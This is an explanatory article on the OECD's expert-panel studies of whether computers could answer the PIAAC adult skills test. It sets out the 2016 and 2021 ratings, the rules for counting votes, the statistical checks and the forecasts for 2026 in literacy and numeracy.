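# The OECD's 2017 pilot study of whether computers could answer the PIAAC adult skills test

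## The adult skills test and how the panel rated computers on it

In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked 11 computer scientists whether existing computer techniques could answer the questions in its test of adult skills. The test covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers, and the panel judged it question by question. Stuart Elliott, who ran this pilot study, published the results in October 2017. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) concluded that computers were close to reproducing the three skills at the proficiency of most workers who use them. The results summarize expert opinion about what a small team could have built at the time, and nobody ran a program on the test.

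### Why Elliott used a test made for people

In a 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott complained that the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) and work had stalled. One side cited surprising things computers could now do without comparing them with the full range of tasks in real jobs. The other extrapolated from earlier technologies without showing that AI was comparable.

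Most researchers who tried to estimate how much work computers could automate started from occupations. Révai, Staneva and Baret describe the best-known estimate in a 2021 OECD chapter on the background to this work. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, using the task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Frey and Osborne then estimated the statistical relation between those labels and nine O*NET variables for things computers did badly, such as original thinking and negotiation, and used it to predict the chance of automation for all 700 or so occupations in the database. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, according to the OECD's *Setting the stage* (2023). Two later studies adapted the approach to model individual jobs instead of whole occupations, and estimated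 9% and 14% for the wider sets of countries they each covered.

Révai and colleagues attribute much of the problem with the ratings to the material the raters were given. An O*NET task description is a single line that gives little indication of how hard the task is. Rating a whole occupation combines tasks that computers can do with tasks they cannot, and the rater needs to know both the state of AI and the design of the job. Révai and colleagues think no expert knows both. The descriptions may also leave out abilities that nearly every worker has, such as vision and common sense, and it is unclear whether the raters allowed for them.

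A test question leaves less to guess because the rater sees the text, the wording of the question and the form the answer must take, and can work out what processing a computer would need. A test that a large sample of adults has already taken also provides a known distribution of human scores. Elliott needed that distribution to work out how many people can do better than a computer, which he could not learn from a list of computers' feats. He argued in Issues in Science and Technology that a computer at Level 1 on the OECD's literacy scale would threaten few workers, since few adults read that poorly, but that one at Level 3 would threaten many more, because few adults read better than that.

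### PIAAC and its scale

The test, formally called the Survey of Adult Skills, is part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It tests a representative sample of people aged 16 to 65 in each participating country. They usually take it at home with a trained interviewer, in a session of one to two hours that includes questions about their background and their use of the tested skills at work. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part in the first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. These figures come from *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, a chapter of the OECD's 2023 report on its second rating exercise, which ran in 2021 and 2022 (the 2021 repeat).

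PIAAC's 57 literacy questions use everyday texts, such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and emails. Test takers have to find information in them, connect their parts or judge their arguments, but do not have to write. The 56 numeracy questions deal with matters like budgets, measurements, graphs and maps. The third skill is formally called "problem solving in technology-rich environments". The US National Center for Education Statistics defines it, in *Program for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC)*, as using digital tools and networks to find and evaluate information, communicate and carry out practical tasks.

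Two literacy questions that Elliott describes illustrate the range of difficulty. In a Level 3 question, which is in the middle of the range, the test taker reads a web page about making international telephone calls and has to say when a caller needs a particular code. In a Level 4 question, the test taker looks through search results for books on genetically modified food and picks the one whose author criticizes the arguments on both sides. Half of American adults of working age cannot reliably answer either question.

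PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's difficulty depends on the share of test takers who answer it correctly, and a person's score depends on how many questions they answer correctly and how hard those questions are. A person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their score. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, someone who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question at 250 and a 28% chance at 350.

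The OECD divides the scale into proficiency levels to make it easier to read. Literacy and numeracy have six levels (below Level 1, then Levels 1 to 5), and problem solving has four (below Level 1, then Levels 1 to 3). A person at the bottom of a level can expect to answer about half of that level's questions correctly, and a person in the middle about two-thirds. Success falls quickly on questions above a person's own level. An adult in the middle of Level 2 in literacy correctly answers 92% of Level 1 questions but only 26% of Level 3 questions, according to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* (2023).

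To compare a computer with people on the whole test, one needs to know what adults at each level would score on all the questions together. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, also from the 2023 report, gives these expected scores:

| Adult | Literacy, whole test | Numeracy, whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
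| Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

These percentages depend on the mix of questions. Of the 57 literacy questions, 7 are at Level 1 or below, 15 at Level 2, 23 at Level 3 and 12 at Level 4 or above. A Level 2 adult can expect roughly 7 × 0.92 + 15 × 0.67 + 23 × 0.26 correct answers from the first three groups, which is about 22.5, or 39% of the test. An occasional correct answer among the 12 hardest questions brings the total to 41%. The 67% in the Level 3 row is an average over easy and hard questions. It matches the success criterion only by coincidence, and the corresponding average in numeracy is 74%.

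Each step between rows represents many adults. Across the OECD countries that took part, 54% of adults score below Level 3 in literacy, 35% are at Level 3 and only 10% are above it. A computer whose score rose from 41% to somewhat over 67% would overtake a large share of the adult population.

### The panel and its ground rules

Elliott found his computer scientists through recommendations from social scientists who study the economic effects of AI and from other computer scientists. He wanted experts in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision, machine learning and integrated systems. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* lists all 11: Jill Burstein, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus, Art Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Rebecca Passonneau, Vasile Rus, Vijay Saraswat, Jim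 Spohrer, Mark Steedman and Moshe Vardi.

The computer scientists on the panel had different specialities. Davis, of New York University, works on representing commonsense knowledge; Forbus, of Northwestern University, on reasoning by analogy and about space; and Hobbs, of the University of Southern California, on computational linguistics. Four other people, including the economist Frank Levy, also reviewed the test questions for the project, but the ratings come only from the computer scientists. Elliott described the panel as prominent in the field and broadly familiar with the research on language, which is a fair claim for literacy. But the panel was a small group suggested by colleagues rather than a sample of the profession, and 11 other computer scientists might have rated the questions differently.

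The experts received materials in advance and met for two days. The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, hosted the meeting and paid part of the project's costs. The panel decided what a rating would mean before rating anything.

The panel agreed to judge only existing techniques that researchers had demonstrated in published work, whether or not anyone had a product that could do the task. This was a lower standard than a survey of commercial software would have set. It suited Elliott's purpose because new techniques often take a decade or more to spread through an economy, so what works in a laboratory is an early sign of what employers might adopt.

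No one had reason to build a system for this particular test, so the experts assumed that several people could spend about a year and no more than USD 1 million adapting existing techniques to the questions. Such a team might train a system on similar examples, or supply it with specialised vocabulary or rules for reading charts and tables. Elliott's article compares this effort to what a large company might spend to automate a set of reading tasks that its staff perform often.

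A Yes meant that a modest project could probably get a computer to answer the question. This was a judgement about engineering as much as research, so two experts who agreed on what the techniques could do might still disagree on what a project could build with a million dollars.

Once the rules were set, each expert individually rated every question Yes, Maybe or No, and the group then discussed the ratings. Three of the experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, also rated what computers would be able to do in 2026. Two days left little time for discussion. When someone mentioned a relevant technique, the group seldom did more than name a research article, and the OECD later acknowledged that the experts had been unable to work towards a full common understanding of what computers could do. Elliott then had to turn 11 sets of often differing opinions into a score.

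### From 11 votes to one score

The two OECD reports combine the votes in three ways. For each question, *y* is the number of Yes votes and *n* is the number of No votes, leaving the Maybes aside for now.

- Under the average rule, the question contributes *y* / (*y* + *n*), the share of Yes votes. Elliott used this rule for his main results in 2017.
- Under the majority rule, it contributes 1 if *y* is greater than *n* and 0 if it is smaller. The OECD used this rule in 2023, both for the new ratings and for those of 2016.
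- Under the three-Yes rule, it contributes 1 if *y* is at least 3, and otherwise 0. Elliott used it to estimate an upper bound.

In each case the score for the test is the mean over all its questions. An invented test of five questions, each with 11 votes, shows how far the results can diverge:

| Question | Yes | No | Average rule | Majority rule | Three-Yes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
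| B | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **56%** | **60%** | **80%** |

All three columns use the same votes. If the percentages were scores on the whole literacy test, the first two would put the computer between a Level 2 adult (41%) and a Level 3 adult (67%), and the 80% would put it between Level 3 and Level 4.

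Suppose one expert changes their vote on question C, so that it splits five Yes to six No. The score under the average rule falls only from 56% to 55%. Under the majority rule, the question becomes unsolvable and the score drops from 60% to 40%, about the level of a Level 2 adult. The three-Yes score stays at 80%. One changed vote matters much less on a test of 57 questions, but it can still shift the majority score for a difficulty level with only a dozen questions. The OECD found that a single vote usually decided the harder numeracy questions in its own data, and it called the resulting majority scores arbitrary.

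The average rule is steadier and uses every expert's opinion, but its results are harder to interpret. A Level 3 adult with a 67% chance of answering a question correctly would get about two in three such questions right. If six out of 11 experts say Yes to a question, the resulting 55% is the share of experts who think the computer can answer it, not the computer's chance of success. If the experts split six to five on every question in a test, the average rule would give 55%, which would look like a middling performance even though it reflects disagreement among the experts. The majority rule would give 100% for the same votes. The OECD preferred the majority rule in 2023 because its result, the share of questions that most experts consider solvable, is easier to interpret, although it ignores the minority.

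Elliott's reason for the three-Yes rule was that only a few of the experts might know about a new technique. If three of the 11 are confident, they may have read something the other eight have not. But they may also just be optimists, and the rule doesn't separate these cases, so it makes sense as an upper bound rather than a best estimate.

In 2023 the OECD calculated its results twice, once leaving out the Maybe votes and once counting each as half a Yes. Leaving them out can mean that very few experts decide how a question is rated. With two Yes votes, one No and eight Maybes, only three votes count, and the majority rule marks the question as solvable although the supposedly more generous three-Yes rule does not. Leaving out the Maybes can also produce ties. A question with four Yes votes, four No votes and three Maybes counts as one half under the average rule and as solvable under the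 three-Yes rule, but under the majority rule the OECD drops it from the calculation.

Because Elliott averaged and the OECD later counted majorities, the 2017 and 2023 reports give different scores for the same ratings from 2016.

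## Literacy: what the panel judged in 2016 and again in 2021

Elliott averaged the panel's votes and concluded that computers would do about as well on the literacy test as an adult at Level 2. More than half of adults score at or below that level. According to his article in Issues in Science and Technology, the result was still Level 2 when he dropped the ratings that experts were unsure of, when he used only the questions on which the experts largely agreed, or when he removed the experts with the most extreme views.

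The checks make it unlikely that a few outliers or many hesitant votes produced the result. The check that kept only the questions with high agreement is limited, because it probably discarded many of the questions on which the result was most in doubt. The OECD later found that the panel agreed most on the easiest questions and least on the hardest. All three checks also reuse the votes of the same 11 people, so none would have revealed a technique that most of them had missed.

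Elliott allowed for that possibility by estimating an upper bound in two ways. He applied the three-Yes rule, and he looked at the ratings that Davis, Forbus and Graesser gave for 2026. He considered ten years the limit of any realistic planning horizon for research programs, so their ratings would cover whatever the research then under way might produce. Both methods put computers close to Level 3, but they are not fully independent because the three forecasters also voted in the main exercise.

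### The telephone call and the book search

When the experts explained why the harder questions were hard, they contrasted questions that a keyword search can answer with questions that require a full understanding of the language. The telephone and book questions described earlier are examples, one of each kind.

The wording of the telephone question (Level 3) includes the calling code it asks about. A program can search the web page for that code and return the surrounding passage without understanding what a telephone is. Elliott wrote only that such a search gets close to the answer, presumably because the program still has to pick the right words out of the passage.

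This method fails on the book question (Level 4). Searching for "genetically modified" doesn't help, because every book in the search results is about that, and no other word in the question singles out the right book. A program would have to work out from the short descriptions what each book argues, recognize that one criticizes both supporters and opponents, and connect this to the wording of the question. Elliott reported that questions of this kind were still too difficult for existing techniques. Only 12% of American adults score at Level 4 or 5 and can reliably answer such questions.

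This account fits the OECD's classification of its literacy questions by whether the reader mainly has to locate information, interpret it or evaluate it. All five questions about the telephone page are locating questions, while the two Level 4 questions about the library search require interpretation or evaluation. Locating questions make up 11 of the 15 questions at Level 2, half of those at Level 3 and 3 of the 12 at Level 4 and above. If computers in 2016 could do little more than search, their success should have fallen roughly in line with the share of locating questions.

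### The 2016 votes by difficulty

It did fall at about that rate. For computers, the next table uses figures the OECD published in 2023 after recounting the 2016 votes under the majority rule. The expected scores for adults come from the OECD's results for the average adult and its success rates for someone in the middle of Level 3.

| Question difficulty | Number of questions | Solvable by computers, 2016 | Average adult | Level 3 adult |
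|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 68% | 90% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 43% | 68% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Whole test | 57 | 55% | 50% | 67% |

At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the share of questions judged solvable is within a few points of the share of locating questions. This is consistent with what the experts told Elliott, but it doesn't prove that they said Yes to exactly the locating questions, since some of those also require inference.

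The recount fits the Level 2 finding only loosely. A score of 55% is well above the 41% expected of a Level 2 adult, and the computer column looks much more like the average adult's. Based on the OECD's published success rates, an adult would need a PIAAC score of about 275 to get 55% of these 57 questions right, and Level 3 begins at 276. Under the majority rule, the panel's votes therefore put computers at the very top of Level 2, close to Elliott's upper bound.

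The 20% figure for the hardest questions is unreliable. No whole number of questions out of 12 gives 20%, so most likely two ended in ties, which the OECD leaves out, and the majority said Yes to two of the other ten. One more Yes majority among those ten would have raised the figure to 30%.

On an average question, 75% of the experts who voted Yes or No gave the same answer, which is midway between an even split and unanimity. This figure excludes experts who were unsure. On about 40% of the questions, three or more experts were unsure, so at most eight of the 11 decided the result. Unsure answers became more common as the questions got harder. Counting each Maybe as half a Yes gives computers a somewhat higher score than the 55% in the table.

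### The 2021 repeat

In 2021 the OECD repeated the exercise with 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in the pilot: Davis, Forbus, Graesser, Hobbs, Rus and Spohrer. The five new members were Chandra Bhagavatula, Anthony Cohn, Yvette Graham, José Hernández-Orallo and Michael Witbrock. The OECD says the original group recommended most of them, so the second panel was not an independent check on the first.

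The OECD replaced the two-day meeting with an online survey. The experts received the test a week in advance, then had two weeks to rate all 113 literacy and numeracy questions and could change their answers during that time. The ground rules about existing techniques and a one-year, USD 1 million project stayed much the same, but the OECD now explicitly told the experts to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for numeracy.

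The experts rated each question on a five-point scale, where 0% was a confident No, 50% a Maybe and 100% a confident Yes. They could also answer Don't know. The percentages express confidence, so a rating of 25% means the expert thinks AI probably can't answer the question, not that it would succeed one time in four. To compare the results with 2016's, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No, and 75% and 100% as Yes.

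Ten days after the survey, the group met online for four hours. Each expert had a sheet showing their own ratings next to the group average, and they mainly discussed the questions they had disagreed on. Afterwards they could revise their survey answers. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see how the group rated and then rate again. The aim is to let them learn from each other without giving the most forceful person too much influence. The OECD's version allowed more open conversation than the classical method, partly because there had been so little time in 2016 to discuss particular techniques.

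The 2021 panel's majority considered 80% of the literacy questions solvable by computers, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. The next table, from the OECD's comparison of the two exercises, also shows the results for the six experts who took part in both.

| Question difficulty | Whole panel, 2016 | Whole panel, 2021 | Same six experts, 2016 | Same six experts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
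| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |

An adult would need about 325 points, just short of Level 4, to expect a score of 80%. By this measure, the panel's estimate of computers' literacy rose by about one proficiency level in five years. According to the OECD, giving less weight to hesitant votes or counting Maybes as half a Yes moves the 2021 total only to between 81% and 83%.

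The largest increase was on the hardest questions, where the evidence is also most limited. In 2021 a majority of the experts agreed on only ten of the 12 questions at Level 4 and above, and they judged that computers could answer seven of those ten (70%). When the OECD required two-thirds of the experts to agree, only seven questions qualified, and the share that computers were judged able to answer rose to 86%. The OECD warned against reading much into either figure. At the lower levels, the stricter rule made little difference.

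The OECD attributes the improvement to large pre-trained language models, which learn from large amounts of text before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Early examples such as ELMo, GPT and BERT appeared in 2018, between the two exercises. The experts in 2021 often had OpenAI's later GPT-3 in mind. They finished the survey about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its success cannot have influenced them.

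The experts agreed slightly more than in 2016, with an average majority of 78%, but about 40% of the questions again drew three or more unsure answers. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 46% to 100%. Much of this spread came from a dispute resembling the earlier contrast between keyword search and full understanding. Some experts thought "shallow" processing would be enough for certain questions, because a system could pick the passage whose wording best matched the question without interpreting either. Others thought a system would need "deep" processing of meaning to handle the whole test and similar tasks outside it, and they gave lower ratings.

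The experts disagreed, for example, about a Level 2 question that comes with a short newspaper article and two bar charts ranking ten countries on financial indicators. The test taker has to name two countries whose values fall within a given range, which doesn't require reading the article. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the budget. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions from charts, images and text together, and that building one would take breakthroughs that the budget could not fund. Despite their different ratings, the experts generally agreed that a system trained on enough similar examples could solve most of the questions one at a time, and that no system could yet master the whole test as a highly skilled reader would. They disagreed about which of these two abilities the OECD was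 asking them to rate.

### How firm the increase is

Changing the panel could change the ratings even if computers had stayed the same. The five experts who left after 2016 had given middling to high ratings. Of the five who replaced them, two gave the lowest ratings in the 2021 panel, two gave the highest and one was in between. The six who stayed are a better guide, and their majority score rose from 48% to 85%, a larger increase than the whole panel's. Changes in membership seem to have hidden part of the increase.

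The OECD's statistical tests are weaker evidence of an increase than its wording implies. It compared the 11 average ratings from 2016 with the 11 from 2021 and called the increase significant, with *t*(20) = 1.5 and *p* = 0.08, although researchers usually require a *p*-value below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. The reported value also matches a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of an increase. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.15. Testing in one direction makes the result look stronger. It is defensible if the researchers commit to it beforehand, and few people in 2021 would have expected computers to get worse at reading.

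This test also assumes that the two groups consist of different people, but six experts are in both. If the experts who were optimistic the first time tended to be optimistic the second time, treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated makes a real change harder to detect, so the mistake doesn't necessarily favor the OECD's conclusion.

A paired test avoids the problem by comparing each returning expert's new rating with their earlier one. The OECD reports *t*(5) = 2 and *p* = 0.05, again a one-sided value; the two-sided equivalent is about 0.10. The test includes only six people, five of whom gave higher ratings in 2021. If each person's rating had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least five rising would have been about 11%. Because the OECD did not draw its experts at random from the profession, even a very small *p*-value would be little evidence of what computer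 scientists in general believed.

Rus, the exception, told the group that his ratings had fallen because he read the exercise differently, not because he thought the technology had got worse. In 2021 he imagined a more general system that would handle literacy tasks as flexibly as a person does. By his account, the whole-panel and paired results both understate the improvement. But his case also shows a weakness in the paired comparison, which uses the same experts in both years but can't ensure that they interpret the task the same way. Other experts may have changed how they read the instructions without mentioning it, which could have raised or lowered their ratings.

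The increase is probably real, because it appears in the judgments of both the whole panel and the six returning members, and under several ways of counting. The field had also made a well-documented advance between the two assessments. The size of the increase is much less certain.

### Forecasts for 2026

Under the majority rule, Davis, Forbus and Graesser's 2016 ratings imply that computers in 2026 would be able to answer 91% of the Level 3 questions and 80% of those at Level 4 and above. A Level 3 adult can expect to answer 68% and 29%. Yet Elliott had taken the same three experts' ratings to mean performance close to Level 3. The counting rule may explain much of the difference. If two of the three experts voted Yes on every question, the average rule would give computers 67%, which is a Level 3 adult's score on the whole test, but the majority rule would give them 100%.

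In 2021 all 11 experts made forecasts for 2026, five years ahead instead of ten. For each literacy question, a majority expected computers to be able to answer it, so the forecast is 100% even if some experts disagreed. Several said they often make predictions over three to five years when they apply for research grants, and the OECD considers forecasts over such periods more likely to be precise.

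The 2021 ratings also provide a halfway check on the 2016 forecasts for 2026. At Level 4 and above, the new panel already put computers at 70%, most of the way to the 80% the three experts had forecast. At Level 3, it put them at 68%, well short of the forecast 91%.

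## Numeracy and problem solving: where the experts disagreed

The pilot placed computers near Level 2 in numeracy and in problem solving with computers, as it had in literacy. According to the OECD, more than half of adults are at or below that level in all three areas. Level 2 is a higher rank in problem solving than in the other two, because it is the second highest of four bands. The 2021 repeat left out problem solving, so the pilot's ratings in that area can't be compared with later ones.

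The OECD repeated the numeracy ratings. The numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points over the same five years in which the literacy score rose by 25, though hardly anyone involved believed that computers had got worse at arithmetic.

### The spread in 2016

The OECD has published average numeracy ratings for the six experts who took part both times. Each figure is the share of Yes votes among an expert's Yes and No votes. The bottom row is the simple mean of the six.

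| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | −68 |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +29 |
| Mean | 58% | 67% | +8 |

In 2016 Hobbs thought existing techniques could handle nearly every question he gave a definite answer on, while Davis thought they could handle about one in five. Both had seen the same questions, agreed to the same ground rules and attended the same two-day meeting. Many of their colleagues were undecided, and about half the numeracy questions drew three or more unsure answers, compared with about 40% of the literacy questions.

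On average, 74% of the experts who voted Yes or No on a question gave the same answer, almost the same share as in literacy. This is compatible with the apparently lower agreement in the table. If Davis and Graesser vote No and six others vote Yes, the majority is 75%, and if the same two dissent on most questions, their own averages end up very low. The majorities were largest on the easiest questions (84%) and smallest at Level 4 and above (64%).

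### Counting bottles

One numeracy question shows a picture of packaged bottles, which the test taker has to count. Most adults find it easy, and the numerical part would be easy for a computer too. But the OECD reports that the experts rated computers lower on this question than on any other, because the packaging makes many of the bottles unrecognizable to a machine.

In general terms, Davis objects that people who design tests for humans take for granted the basic features of intelligence that all test takers share, because they want to tell people apart or judge whether someone is fit for a task. The designers of a numeracy test, for example, don't need to check that an adult can see a bottle. A computer may therefore get such a question wrong because it lacks an ability the designers assumed, rather than the one they meant to measure.

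Some of the experts proposed first listing the abilities each question requires, then rating computers on each ability separately. The panel would have had to agree on a set of ability categories and on which of them each question needed. In 2021 the OECD tried a simpler method, letting experts who doubted that AI could do a whole task write down which parts it could do. Only a few of them did so, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), and the project team dropped the question from later exercises. The numeracy scores therefore still mix arithmetic with vision, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

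The low rating on the bottle question is a misleading measure of whether computers can reason with numbers. But it is the right rating for a warehouse manager who wants stock counted, because a computer has to make out the bottles before it can count them.

The same problem may explain an odd pattern in the 2021 ratings. The majority judged that computers could answer 67% of the questions at Level 1 and below but 75% of those at Level 2, whereas a Level 2 adult answers 89% of the easiest group correctly. The experts were also unsure most often about the easiest questions, which typically involve counting and recognizing simple pictures or graphs. The group has only nine questions, though, so the gap could be due to chance.

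### How the same votes gave Level 2 and 80%

In 2021 the majority score on the full numeracy test was 66%. If that was 14 points below the 2016 score, the OECD's recount of the 2016 votes must have given computers about 80%. A Level 3 adult can expect to score 74% and a Level 4 adult 90%. The same panel's votes therefore put computers near Level 2 in Elliott's report but above the middle of Level 3 in the OECD's recount.

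Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule. Elliott's own numeracy percentages are not needed to see this, because the average rule's result can be roughly reconstructed from the OECD's figures. Suppose that 80% of the questions had a Yes majority, that the other 20% had a No majority, and that every majority was of the average size, 74%. On the questions with a No majority, 26% of the votes were then Yes. The average rule would give

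0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.26 ≈ 0.64.

A score of 64% is about midway between a Level 2 adult's 52% and a Level 3 adult's 74%. The estimate ignores ties and assumes that Yes and No majorities were equally large. If the No majorities were narrower, as seems likely on the harder questions, the true figure would be somewhat higher. "Near Level 2" is then a cautious description of a borderline result. Elliott may also have handled the Maybe votes differently, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

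The two rules differ most at Level 3 and above, where the experts were often almost evenly split and the average rule gives scores close to 50%. The OECD has since said that scores under the average rule are not comparable to human scores, which weakens the pilot's Level 2 finding in numeracy. But replacing that finding with the 80% figure would mean relying on majorities that one expert could have reversed.

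### The fall that probably did not happen

The reported fall was steepest on the hardest questions, at 35 percentage points for Level 4 and above. At Level 3 it was 19 points, or 16 in the OECD's later volume. But the test has only six questions at Level 4 and above. In 2021 the experts reached a majority on five of them, and the majority was Yes on two (40%). The implied figure for 2016 is 75%, which with six questions can only mean a Yes majority on three out of four, with ties on the other two. The 35-point drop therefore reflects one fewer Yes majority and one fewer tie.

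The panel had also changed. Among the six experts who stayed, the majority score rose from around 70% to 86% at Level 2 and below, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. Weighted by the number of questions, it rose from roughly 59% to 86%. The same six experts' average rating rose by only 8 points because Rus's rating fell from 70% to 2%, which lowered the average even though a majority could outvote him. The other five experts' ratings rose by 24 points on average.

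Neither of the OECD's statistical tests showed a significant change, either for the two full groups (*t*(24) = 0.89, *p* = 0.19) or for the six returning experts (*t*(5) = 0.49, *p* = 0.65). With so few people and such large swings in both directions, a significant result was very unlikely. The OECD concluded that changes in numeracy were hard to determine because the answer depended on which experts were counted.

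Rus said his rating fell for the same reason as in literacy, because he had imagined a more general system in 2021. Forbus, who was also told to imagine one system for the whole test, raised his rating from 51% to 98%. The OECD does not give his reasons, but his rating is typical of the experts who treated the questions as separate, narrow problems. Those who imagined a general ability to reason about quantities in any form gave much lower ratings.

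The experts discussed one Level 2 question at length. It shows a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles she drives on work trips, and the test taker has to work out her expenses for the latest trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. One group argued that developers could solve it by training an existing question-answering system further on enough similar tables. Those who disagreed accepted that this might work for the logbook, but still rated the question low because they doubted that anyone could build solutions for all the numeracy questions and combine them in one system.

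This had been a milder problem in literacy, where most of the material is text. The numeracy questions include more graphs, images, tables and maps, so "one system for the whole test" is a much larger demand. The experts described three ways of meeting it, in the OECD's account:

- One of the optimists proposed a separate program for each type of question, with a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to pass each question to the right one. The experts considered this feasible given enough training data, but useful only for PIAAC and liable to fail if the tasks changed slightly.
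- An expert with middling ratings would have engineered components for language, images, analogies and problem solving, and combined them.
- Some of the pessimists wanted one model trained on many kinds of task and data at once. Research on such models was still at an early stage, hence their low ratings.

The OECD told the experts to imagine a single system but did not say how general it had to be, and the experts disagreed about that. The classifier design meets the instruction because it is one system that takes in every question, so an expert could follow the instruction and still be rating a collection of narrow solutions. The two sides agreed, as closely as they had on literacy, that narrow solutions could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was out of reach.

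None of the 11 experts changed a rating after the discussion at the group meeting. In the final results, which include four specialists who joined later, five of the 15 raters gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave average ratings between 80% and 100%. The majority on each question averaged 62%. When the OECD required two-thirds of the voters to agree, only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions met that threshold, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions. When it also gave hesitant votes less weight, three numeracy questions met it.

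The experts in 2021 were nonetheless more certain than those in 2016. Three or more were unsure on only 18% of the questions, even though the group had grown to 15. The OECD suggests that experts hesitated in 2016 because there was little research on such problems, which also made it easier for them to agree, and that the growing literature then made them more certain but less likely to agree. This explains the hesitation better than the agreement, since the experts' averages already ranged from 19% to 98% in 2016.

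The OECD also suggests that the scarcity of research led the 2016 panel to overestimate computers. The experts said that the numeracy tasks were no harder for AI than the literacy tasks, but that researchers and companies had shown less interest in them. Work on AI and mathematics had focused on other problems, such as proving theorems automatically and verifying software. The OECD concluded from the discussion that AI's numeracy capabilities had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021. That is a reasonable view of the technology, but it is hard to reconcile with the ratings of Forbus, Graesser and Davis, which rose by 29 to 47 points.

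### Four specialists and a different disagreement

The OECD responded by recruiting four researchers who worked on mathematical reasoning in AI: Pradeep Dasigi, Daniel Hendrycks, Aviv Keren and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski. It chose them for their publications and conference work. They rated the numeracy questions in September 2022.

The new raters received a fuller description of what PIAAC means by numeracy, along with nine sample questions. Each rater first had to describe a system that could take the whole test, then rate that system on each question. The OECD replaced the USD 1 million budget with the scale of a major commercial AI project, because the earlier experts had thought the sum too small. Raters could also assume some conversion of the answer format, so that a computer would not fail merely because it had to click on something.

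The four experts found the task clear, and the variety of the questions no longer troubled them. They still disagreed, however. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly positive ratings and two were in the middle. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was 24 points, down from 35 among the 11 raters in 2021 but close to the pilot's 22.

This time they disagreed about timing. Researchers had recently released MATH, a set of mathematical problems for testing AI, and language models adapted to quantitative work, such as Google's Minerva. Leading laboratories were also working on models that could process images as well as text. The three specialists who gave middling to high ratings reasoned that, at this pace, a project started then would succeed in less than a year. The fourth agreed that the techniques would probably pass within a year, but he rated them as they stood, and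 they could not yet pass.

The preparation allowance had created this ambiguity from the start. In a field that changes slowly, it hardly matters whether the techniques themselves improve during the year allowed for adapting them, but in 2022 the rating depended on it. The OECD concluded that future instructions should use shorter time frames.

Overall, the four specialists' majority results resembled those of the earlier 11, and the OECD took this as a sign that neither the new instructions nor the different expertise much affected group ratings. Four people are too few to show that, since their votes tie whenever they split two to two. Opposite effects of the instructions and of nine months' progress could also have cancelled out. The OECD then pooled all 15 sets of ratings to get its 66%, so that figure combines two panels that worked at different times under different instructions. This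 is another reason not to read the difference from 2016 as a trend.

### Forecasts for 2026

Davis, Graesser and Forbus, the three experts who made forecasts in 2016, were the panel's greatest sceptics on numeracy, with averages of 19%, 21% and 51%. Their majority expected computers in 2026 to answer 86% of the questions at Level 3 and 40% of those at Level 4 and above. The full panel's majority had judged that computers in 2016 could already answer about 75% of the questions at Level 4 and above. Because the two results come from different groups, comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that computers were expected to get worse at these questions over ten years.

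The same three experts rated the computers of 2016 at 30% on average, so their forecast of 86% at Level 3 implied rapid progress. By 2021 their ratings of current AI averaged 68%. These forecasts had some influence on policy writing. An OECD note on the future of skills cited Elliott's report for the expectation that by 2026 computers would match the literacy and numeracy of 60% to 70% of workers.

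In 2021 all 11 experts made forecasts, and for every numeracy question a majority expected computers to be able to answer it by 2026. The experts disagreed about whether computers in 2021 could work out a salesperson's expenses, for example, but most expected them to be able to within five years. The four specialists, who each gave a single judgement on the whole test five years ahead, also came to 100%.

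## What the report claimed about work, and the limits it acknowledged

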